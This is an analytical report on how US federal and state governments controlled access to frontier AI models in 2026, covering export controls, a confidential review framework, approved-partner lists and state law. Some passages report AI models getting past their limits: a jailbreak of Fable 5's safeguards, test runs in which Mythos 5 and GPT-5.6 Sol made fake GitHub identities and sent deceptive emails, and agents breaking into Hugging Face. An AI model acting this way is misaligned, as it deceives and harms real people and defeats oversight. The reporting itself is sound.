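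Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result, but outside experts reached a similar view. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, sent an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, asking them to lift the order. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories, and by 16 June there were more than 100, according to the Associated Press' *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). The signatories argued that the weakness exposed only ordinary defensive work and that the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, because only defenders would obey it. Stamos had reviewed the research behind Amazon's warning. Not all the signatories were disinterested, since they included security leaders at Nvidia, one of the first Glasswing partners.

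The experts also described models of the Mythos class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reported. That assessment is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 does both more effectively than any other model, and with Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos 5's predecessor was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits. It fairly describes what Amazon got from Fable 5, but it understates what someone could do with Mythos.

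Officials emphasised Anthropic's behaviour more than the details of the jailbreak. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns led to the controls. Sacks accused it of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" and said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. By this account, Anthropic refused a reasonable request soon after giving unfamiliar partners access to Mythos, and the order was a last resort.

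Whether Anthropic was reckless depends on what officials asked for and how long they gave it to comply, which is why the four House members asked for the dates. Anthropic would deserve much of the criticism if it had ignored a documented warning for several days, but the case against it is far weaker if it heard about the problem that same Friday and received no written evidence. It also made a partial concession by training a new filter, though it considered the reported behaviour harmless.

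Concern about the security of government systems may have been another reason for the order. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him on 11 June that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised test. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* repeated the account from The Economist and noted that no government agency had confirmed it. The account would fit an official's remark to Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were hardened. It would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since a flaw in Fable's safeguards does not make Mythos more dangerous.

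But taking the model away from parts of the NSA was a strange way to protect the government's own networks, if those were the concern. The administration also reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. This and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's public celebration of the order made it easier for critics to see the order as punishment for Anthropic's earlier refusal of the Pentagon's terms.

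The published evidence supports demanding that Anthropic fix Fable 5 quickly, and perhaps a short pause during the fix, but it does not justify cutting off every foreign user of both models. Officials may have had classified evidence that justified the cutoff, but they have not described any on the record. Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

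### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order, including at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, helped lead the talks. Dario Amodei mostly stayed out of them, which helped reduce friction, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz (2026) for *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

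On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. An annex listed the partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. About 200 organisations had been using Mythos earlier in the month, which means many of them were still excluded.

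The letter dealt with nationality by approving employers. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to an organisation listed in the annex or to its foreign employees, whatever their citizenship. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use the model again. The letter covered a French engineer at an approved American bank, for example, but not one who moved to a firm outside the annex.

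Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, without explaining what that involved. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change.

Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. That assessment is awkward for the government, because the old safeguards had prompted the order.

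Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. The table shows separately what export law required at each stage and who could use the models.

| Period in 2026 | Licence needed for foreign users | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | No | The public (Fable 5) and Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 to 26 June | Yes, for both models | No ordinary customers |
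| 26 to 30 June | Yes, except for Mythos 5 at listed organisations and Anthropic | Listed organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them (Mythos 5) |
| From 1 July | No | The public (Fable 5) and approved US organisations (Mythos 5) |

### What still binds Anthropic

The licence requirements from the June letters are no longer in force, but the commitments Anthropic made to get the controls lifted remain. Spencer Fane lists three from Lutnick's letter of 30 June: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

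The detailed terms are not public. The letter sets no test for what would count as a breach, and gives Anthropic no right to a warning, a hearing or an appeal. The reservation added little to the Bureau's power, because the Bureau could send a new "is informed" letter to any developer anyway and defend its authority later. But Anthropic now knows what might prompt a new letter, so it has a strong reason to keep its promises even if no court can enforce them.

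Anthropic published a longer list of its own. It promised designated agencies earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so they could test the models and safeguards before broad release. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, provide computing power for government research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. It did not promise to give officials each new partner's name before opening an account. The commitment on "releases" might cover that, depending on what the two sides agreed in private.

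Anthropic went further than its published promises. When the controls ended, it could legally have offered Mythos 5 to its foreign Glasswing partners without a licence, but it restored the model only to US organisations that the government had approved.

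## Federal review and the approved customer list, June to December 2026

OpenAI, like Anthropic, restricted a model when no law required it. It held back a new model in June 2026 because officials asked it to. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that called for a voluntary system of federal reviews, but officials did not finish the rules until August and have kept them confidential.

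### What the June executive order says

Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. That draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order he signed allows up to 30 days.

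The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold that the government sets through classified tests. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA, the President's science adviser and others. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

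The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to design the tests and a framework for working with developers. They were to consult the Commerce Department through NIST. This was a modest role for the department, whose testing centre, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by early May, according to *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026). A Georgetown University analyst told Gold that the centre had far less staff and computing power than the companies it tested.

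Under the framework, a developer would be able to:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access.

A developer that does none of these things is not breaking any rule. The 30 days are a maximum, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that the order does not require a company to delay its launch if federal testers are still working.

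The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the section as their authority for a licence, but another clause preserves departments' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department relied on export law when it imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the requirement a stark contradiction of the order. The requirement clearly went against the order's voluntary approach, but the order's text had left export powers in place.

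The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If officials refused to accept a bank as a trusted partner, neither the bank nor the developer could use the order to challenge the refusal.

### Whether it covers new users

Tech Times pointed out that the order's text puts the 30-day review before a model goes to trusted partners, although many press accounts described it as a review before public release. The order therefore covers the start of a restricted preview, but it is much less clear about what happens afterwards.

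Suppose a developer wants to give a covered model to 50 partners on 1 September and to another 100 on 1 November. If it uses the full 30-day review period, it gives the government access from 2 August and works with officials to choose the first 50. The order does not start a new review period before the November release, because the model has already gone to trusted partners. The provision on selecting partners could apply to the other 100, since they would also get early access. But the order sets no deadline for submitting their names and does not specify who decides if the developer and the officials disagree.

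The order doesn't mention some other ways of widening access, such as a partner letting thousands more of its employees use the model, a company reselling it, or a developer loosening its filters. A stronger version of the model might need its own review if the NSA designated it as a covered model. The order also doesn't cover the later move from preview to public release, which officials slowed down for OpenAI.

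Anthropic added about 50 organisations to Mythos without showing officials their names, which would be a borderline case under the framework. Even if the framework had existed in May, Anthropic could at most have skipped an optional procedure for choosing partners with officials.

Another part of the order encourages wider access by directing CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples, and the first previews had mostly excluded organisations of these kinds. A federal role in choosing partners could therefore add organisations to a developer's list as well as remove them.

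### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI was the next company to face the government's concerns, before the framework existed. It had planned an open launch for its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June. Two days later, the company started a limited preview instead of the open launch. Altman called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it.

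OpenAI did not think the model needed such a restriction. When the company tested Sol on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI rated it below "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. The company acknowledged that tests cannot capture every way of combining a model with other tools, and said this was one reason for a phased release.

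Accounts of the preview differ on how much control officials had over the customers:

- OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government.
- An Associated Press story carried by WPXI says that the administration approved the partners.
- The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, says that the government was approving access customer by customer.

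OpenAI's wording would fit only notifying the government, while the other two reports describe approval. All three can be true if OpenAI sent in the names and waited for a reply before opening each customer's account. Approval is probably the better description, because two news organisations reported it and OpenAI had a reason to choose milder words while it was still negotiating.

The group had only roughly 20 partners. On the same day, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to return Mythos 5 to more than 100 listed institutions. Anthropic's list had legal force because a licence requirement still applied to everyone else. No known legal order backed OpenAI's list, but companies left off it still had no access to Sol.

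OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, defenders and foreign partners. It accepted the preview as a short-term step and the best route to a wide release within weeks. The Commerce Department had also just used export controls on OpenAI's main rival, which very likely affected the company's decision.

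CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer the centre's questions. The Commerce Department then approved a public launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*, which cited Axios. OpenAI opened Sol to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

Quartz (2026) reported that Altman named Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as the officials involved. He described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI dealt with them. The order had the NSA decide which models to cover and gave Commerce only a consulting role, but Commerce led much of this review. Sol's abilities in biology and programming also drew federal scrutiny, although the order's threshold concerns only hacking.

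### Who chose the customers in July

A week after Sol's public launch, two people told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those decisions themselves, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). One of the people said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future previews.

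A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The official told CNBC that companies take part in tests and meetings by choice, and that they alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

The official was right about the law on 17 July, since Lutnick had already withdrawn the licence requirements on Anthropic's models and the June order gives nobody a veto. But the statement is hard to accept as a description of what had just happened to OpenAI, which had wanted to launch openly in June and held off because officials asked. OpenAI made that decision itself, but under considerable pressure, and then waited for Commerce before going further.

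CNBC also linked the change to Gold Eagle, a programme the administration had launched that week with private companies to find and fix software flaws. A person familiar with the matter said it would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies get new models. The June order called for a clearinghouse of this kind, but assigned it to coordinate searches for flaws, check the results and distribute patches.

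The clearinghouse has a practical reason to know who is using the models. Fifty companies that scan the same open-source program could send its maintainers 50 reports of one bug, and the order directs the clearinghouse to prevent such overlaps. To do that, it needs a list of users but not the power to reject anyone. If CNBC's source was right, officials had given Gold Eagle a job that the order does not mention.

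The report suggested that the future of Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak was in doubt. Neither company fully handed over its selection process to the government. In October Anthropic reorganised its vetting programme and moved the Glasswing partners into it, and in November OpenAI chose a small group of customers for GPT-6 Cyber. It is unclear how many of those customers' names officials saw beforehand.

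### The confidential framework

The order's 60-day period ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said that agencies had completed the framework on time, but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

On 4 August, officials went through the framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies agreed to the arrangement. Officials also told them the government would not publish the framework, though it planned a public event later that month to promote it, according to Semafor.

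Everything known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. They told Axios that it covers models that are closed (the developer does not publish the weights), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The last condition could cover biological or other dangers that the order's cyber threshold leaves out. However, a source told Nolan that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

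Nolan described several other terms:

- Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release.
- They should send a version as close to launch-ready as possible, and not an early checkpoint from training.
- Officials from several parts of the government carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.
- The model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the rules limit employees' access to it.

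Nolan took the last of these to mean that a company's own staff may have to stop or reduce their use of a model while the government examines it. If so, the framework applies to companies' internal use of unreleased models, which most proposals for regulating AI have overlooked.

It makes sense to ask for a launch-ready version because officials can then test the safeguards customers will encounter, whereas an early checkpoint might have no filters. But a late review leaves the developer little time to fix serious problems, and the results go out of date when the developer changes the safeguards. If a developer changed its filters after a review as much as Anthropic did between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, officials would have tested a different product from the one on sale. The reported terms don't require developers to notify officials of such changes or of new partners.

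#### Models outside the framework

The framework explicitly exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download, from its restrictions once a developer has released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A list of approved customers could hardly work for a file that anyone can copy. The exemption also covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most. CNBC reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6.

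American companies that publish their weights avoid the delay, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. Smaller developers of closed models can't easily volunteer for a procedure they haven't seen. People familiar with the August meeting told Semafor that firms left out of it might not take part for this reason. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that officials would give the details only to participating companies.

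The secrecy continued into the autumn. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even say that one took place. Altman nevertheless volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and called the process "productive". In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed among the unanswered questions which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

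In September Axios reported that it was still unclear how a company should approach the government, who reviews the models and which models are covered. One source said the definition amounted to officials telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. That might be enough for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose staff talk to officials regularly, but it gives a company with no contacts in Washington almost no guidance.

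### The trusted partner list

The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership of the government's "trusted partner" programme may be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. Members get the most advanced models before the public does. A bank on the list could use a new model to search its systems for flaws while its competitors waited, so membership is valuable even if the wait is only a few weeks.

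Officials and companies have used the phrase "trusted partners" for different groups, which has caused some of the confusion. In the June order, it means organisations that a developer and the government choose together. Lutnick used it for the institutions in the annex to his letter about Mythos 5, and OpenAI used it for the 20 or so early users of GPT-5.6. Nobody has published any of the lists, so outsiders cannot tell how much they overlap.

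The government may keep one standing list of approved partners or approve them separately for each model. The Information describes a programme with members, which suggests a standing list, but CNBC's source spoke of approving the partners in each rollout, which suggests separate decisions. With a standing list, a developer could add a listed hospital group to a rollout immediately, and officials would have no reason to object. If officials decide model by model, the group would need approval each time, and a slow reply would delay its access.

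Officials might not learn from either system how widely an approved organisation uses a model. Lutnick's June letter approved whole employers, so a large company could give thousands of people access without any change to the list. A list could also leave out small organisations that would be easy to supervise but unlikely to attract officials' attention.

Foreign organisations had the least chance of early access. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in early July that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models, although Anthropic and officials were still working on Glasswing, whose planned expansion covered more than 15 countries. Export law did not require the block once Lutnick had withdrawn the controls, but the Commerce Department could reinstate them, so Anthropic had good reason not to reopen access abroad on its own.

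### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

Anthropic kept to this approach with its next restricted model, Mythos 5.1. It announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was coordinating with the US government to include more domestic and international partners as soon as possible. The announcement, which enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reported in Greek, presents wider release as Anthropic's aim and the government as involved in the timing, but doesn't specify whether Anthropic would wait for the government's consent.

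The UK AI Security Institute was among those without access. It had routinely tested leading models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The official added that the companies are American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

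The June order does not mention foreign testers, but it lets a developer give the US government access before "other trusted partners". If the British institute counts as one of those partners, the request followed the same sequence. Under the order, though, the government's early access would be optional and last no more than 30 days. The accounts of the request give no time limit.

The sequence does not necessarily exclude the institute. OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for US review before releasing it. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, said his staff had also tested Astra before its release, but acknowledged that they had not received Mythos 5.1.

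It is less certain that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request. Mint wrote that the company appeared to have followed the request, but Anthropic's stated reason was that the model was available only to US organisations. That restriction would have excluded the institute anyway. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters for its report *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

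The institute had been using Mythos 5 as recently as July. Nolan reported that in its tests that month, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. These included creating fake identities on the programming site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet and turned off key cyber safeguards, and it has since been building stricter network controls. US officials did not cite these tests as a reason for their request, but such tests can put real systems at risk as well as reveal problems before customers run into them.

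Delaying the institute's testing also has a downside for the United States. The institute's work on Fable 5 showed that its testers can find weaknesses a developer would want to know about before launch. If they start after the US review, the developer has less time to act on what they find. For Anthropic the delay was temporary, since the institute tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November.

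### The accord and the position in December

In late September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House. House Speaker Mike Johnson said it set common standards for the industry, and Trump posted the document on Truth Social. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *בכירי חברות ה-AI חתמו על הסכם עם טראמפ*.

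Under the accord, each company will put in place four layers of control and auditing. Companies must also have strong internal systems to monitor what their models can do and how well the models keep to the goals and principles set for them. These provisions, which ynet quoted, cover a company's supervision of its own models and do not require it to tell the government before adding partners, loosening safeguards or otherwise widening access.

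Better monitoring could still help officials indirectly. A company that measures its models' abilities more often should notice sooner when an update has made a restricted model more dangerous, which would give it a specific finding to report. Whether it reports the finding would depend on its other commitments, such as Anthropic's June promise to the Commerce Department to work with the government on future releases. Companies have not yet reached either of the accord's milestones, which are 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027.

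Trump added an AI task force, which he named the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to the Washington Examiner. The new task force made it even harder for developers to know which office to notify. Commerce had approved the launch of GPT-5.6, the Office of the National Cyber Director had made the request about British testing, and under the June order the NSA decides which models are covered.

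Developers have continued to restrict their strongest models. In October, Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported. Outsiders can't tell from the restriction alone whether the company wanted it or officials asked for it. The public learned of the government's role in the GPT-5.6 preview on the first day because OpenAI announced it.

Under Anthropic's terms for Mythos 5.2, vetted applicants can use the model through its Cyber Verification Program, and other businesses can use it indirectly through Claude Security. Access is much wider than Anthropic announced for Mythos 5.1, which at first went only to a set of US organisations. The terms explain how Anthropic vets applicants, but it is unclear whether officials also see an applicant's name before the account opens.

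### Law, requests and company choices

The table separates the legal status of each step from the pressure that may have influenced a company. Only the June export controls legally bound a developer.

| Step in 2026 | Law, request or company choice |
|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements, May | Company choice, under voluntary agreements |
| June executive order | Law for the federal agencies it instructs; voluntary for developers |
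| Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 12 to 30 June | Law, though on a disputed reading of the government's powers |
| GPT-5.6 limited to about 20 partners, 26 June to 9 July | Government request, which OpenAI accepted under protest |
| Mythos 5 only for approved US organisations, from 1 July | Company choice, after Anthropic promised to cooperate on releases |
| Government approval of partners in future previews, July | Reported by anonymous sources; the White House said companies decide |
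| Confidential framework, August | Government request; companies may decline |
| OpenAI's submission of GPT-6 Astra for review, by September | Company choice, at the government's invitation |
| Mythos 5.1 only for US organisations, by September | Company choice, in coordination with officials |
| New models withheld from the UK institute until US review, September | Government request |
| AI accord, late September | Signed commitment by companies; not a statute |
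| Gemini 4 Carbon only for selected users, October | Company restriction; any government role is unclear |
| Mythos 5.2 for vetted applicants, November | Company choice; any government check on applicants is unclear |

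## What state and European law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act regulate developers of the most advanced models, but none requires them to notify a government each time they add a partner to a restricted preview. The laws impose duties when a developer first makes a model available and again if the model changes enough. A developer is therefore more likely to have to provide new documentation when it loosens a model's safeguards than when it doubles its number of partners.

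### Which developers the state laws cover

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, about three months before Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A developer whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

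New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has nearly identical definitions in the amended text from the New York State Senate. It applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, wherever the company is based. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by that date through a portal that is already open, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

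Companies that only use, host or build products on someone else's model are not frontier developers, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A security firm that resells a restricted model inside its own product therefore does not have to report to either state, even if it brings the model to thousands of new users.

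### What a developer must publish

A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its own safety rules. A system card like the one for Mythos Preview is enough if it contains all this.

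Neither state requires the developer to send the report to an official beforehand or imposes a waiting period, so a company can publish the report and open access at the same time. The report must describe general conditions of use, such as a limit to defensive security work, but need not give the partners' names, number or countries. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security if they explain the redaction as far as they can and keep the full version for five years.

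The legal definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much of what worried Anthropic about Mythos. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological or chemical weapon or evading human control. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack that a criminal directed personally, using an exploit written by Mythos, would probably not count, however much damage it caused. A developer could comply with both laws while saying little about the danger that led it to restrict the model.

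### Whether a restricted preview counts as deployment

Both states define "deploy" as letting a third party use, change or copy a frontier model, or combine it with other software. The definition doesn't mention the public, so giving access to one outside company counts as deployment. It excludes giving a third party the model for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it.

The exception clearly fits a government institute that tests a model before launch, but it fits Project Glasswing badly because Anthropic's partners were searching their own software for flaws. Anthropic learned about the model from their results, but the programme's purpose was to repair the software. The same is true of OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. A preview of this kind is therefore a deployment, and the transparency report is due by the day the first partner starts work.

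Many Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it on 7 April. Under this reading, if Anthropic had published no report by then, its compliance during those weeks depends on whether the partners were mainly evaluating the model. They may well have been, since companies often try out a product before relying on it. But a trial can gradually become ordinary use, and SB 53 gives no test for when the main purpose has changed.

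Once a developer has properly begun a preview, adding partners creates no new duty under SB 53. The law requires a report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, and later partners receive the same model as the first ones. SB 53 therefore required no report about the roughly 50 unfamiliar organisations over which Anthropic and the White House were in dispute.

#### Weaker safeguards

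Changing the safeguards is harder to classify because neither state defines "substantially modified". Each law instead requires large developers to explain in their published safety framework how they decide when a change is big enough to need a new report, so the company largely sets its own test. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, found a similar gap in SB 53's rule on changes to the framework itself. A developer that makes a "material modification" to the framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, but the law doesn't define that phrase either.

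OpenAI's two ways of loosening GPT-5.6 for vetted users show why the wording matters. The extra training behind GPT-5.6-Cyber changed the weights, so it is easy to describe as modified. Filters are separate software, so a developer could argue that turning them off leaves the model unchanged. Accepting this argument would have done little harm with GPT-5.6, which still refused most advanced requests without its filters. If a model's safety depended mostly on its filters, accepting it would let the developer avoid reporting a very large change.

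#### Promises a developer can be held to

SB 53 allows California's attorney general to seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to follow its own safety framework. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. New York penalizes the same failures by up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

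A developer could create a notice duty for itself this way. If its framework promised to give a federal agency the names of new partners before they got access, breaking the promise could cost it money in state court. Anthropic's general statements about working closely with officials would be much harder to enforce, and this provision does not cover those it made outside its framework. A cautious company lawyer therefore also has a reason to keep specific promises out of the framework.

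### What the states hear directly

Officials receive some information that the public does not. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. New York will require the same. Neither summary has to cover what outside partners do with a model.

Both states also require reports of "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports come after something has gone wrong, and the definition of an incident is narrow. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The members of an online forum who reportedly got into Mythos on its launch day never had the weights, and nobody is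 known to have been hurt, so their intrusion does not seem to qualify. California decided that even the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Unlike California, New York will require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The requirement starts in January, and statements go to the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services. A preview like Glasswing would need one, since JPMorganChase, one of the first Glasswing partners, is based in New York. The statement lists the developer's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. The developer must also pay a share of the office's costs. Operating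 without a statement can cost $1,000 a day.

The developer must file this statement before deployment. It identifies the developer but includes nothing about the developer's customers. The developer must renew it every two years, when ownership of the model changes, or when the information in it changes materially. The filing is a registration rather than a licence, because the law doesn't give DIGIT an express power to reject a complete statement.

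DIGIT could require developers to notify it of wider access without new legislation. The Act lets it adopt rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The disclosure statement must also contain all the information DIGIT requires. If that included the organisations in each restricted preview, adding a partner might count as a material change and oblige the developer to file again. Developers would probably object that the Act lists what the statement should contain and that customers are not on the list. Even if DIGIT won that argument, developers would file again only after the change, so DIGIT would need a separate rule to get advance notice. California's emergency office has no comparable general power to write rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out.

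### Amendments and federal pre-emption

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. She signed the revision, which brought the law much closer to California's, on 27 March 2026. It postponed the law's start to January 2027 and replaced a test based on computing power with the $500 million revenue test for large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reported that by late November the state was preparing to enforce the law and the attorney general had announced a dedicated AI unit.

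California's lawmakers seem to have left the main duties in SB 53 unchanged in 2026. They did pass SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations to check AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, with requirements starting in 2029 (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it after the Hugging Face break-in.

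In November Governor Gavin Newsom published a panel's proposals for a much stronger law. The proposals would let the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and let officials order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The deadline for reporting a critical incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verifiers would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings.

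Testing during deployment could reveal that a developer had weakened its safeguards, but accounts of the proposals don't mention any requirement to give notice of new customers. The proposals have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them, and members can't introduce new bills until 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

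California's Department of Technology must also recommend, by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. That list omits "deploy", the definition that matters most for a restricted preview.

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine called the New York and California laws possible prime targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said it was absurd for the federal government to do nothing on AI and tell the states to do nothing either.

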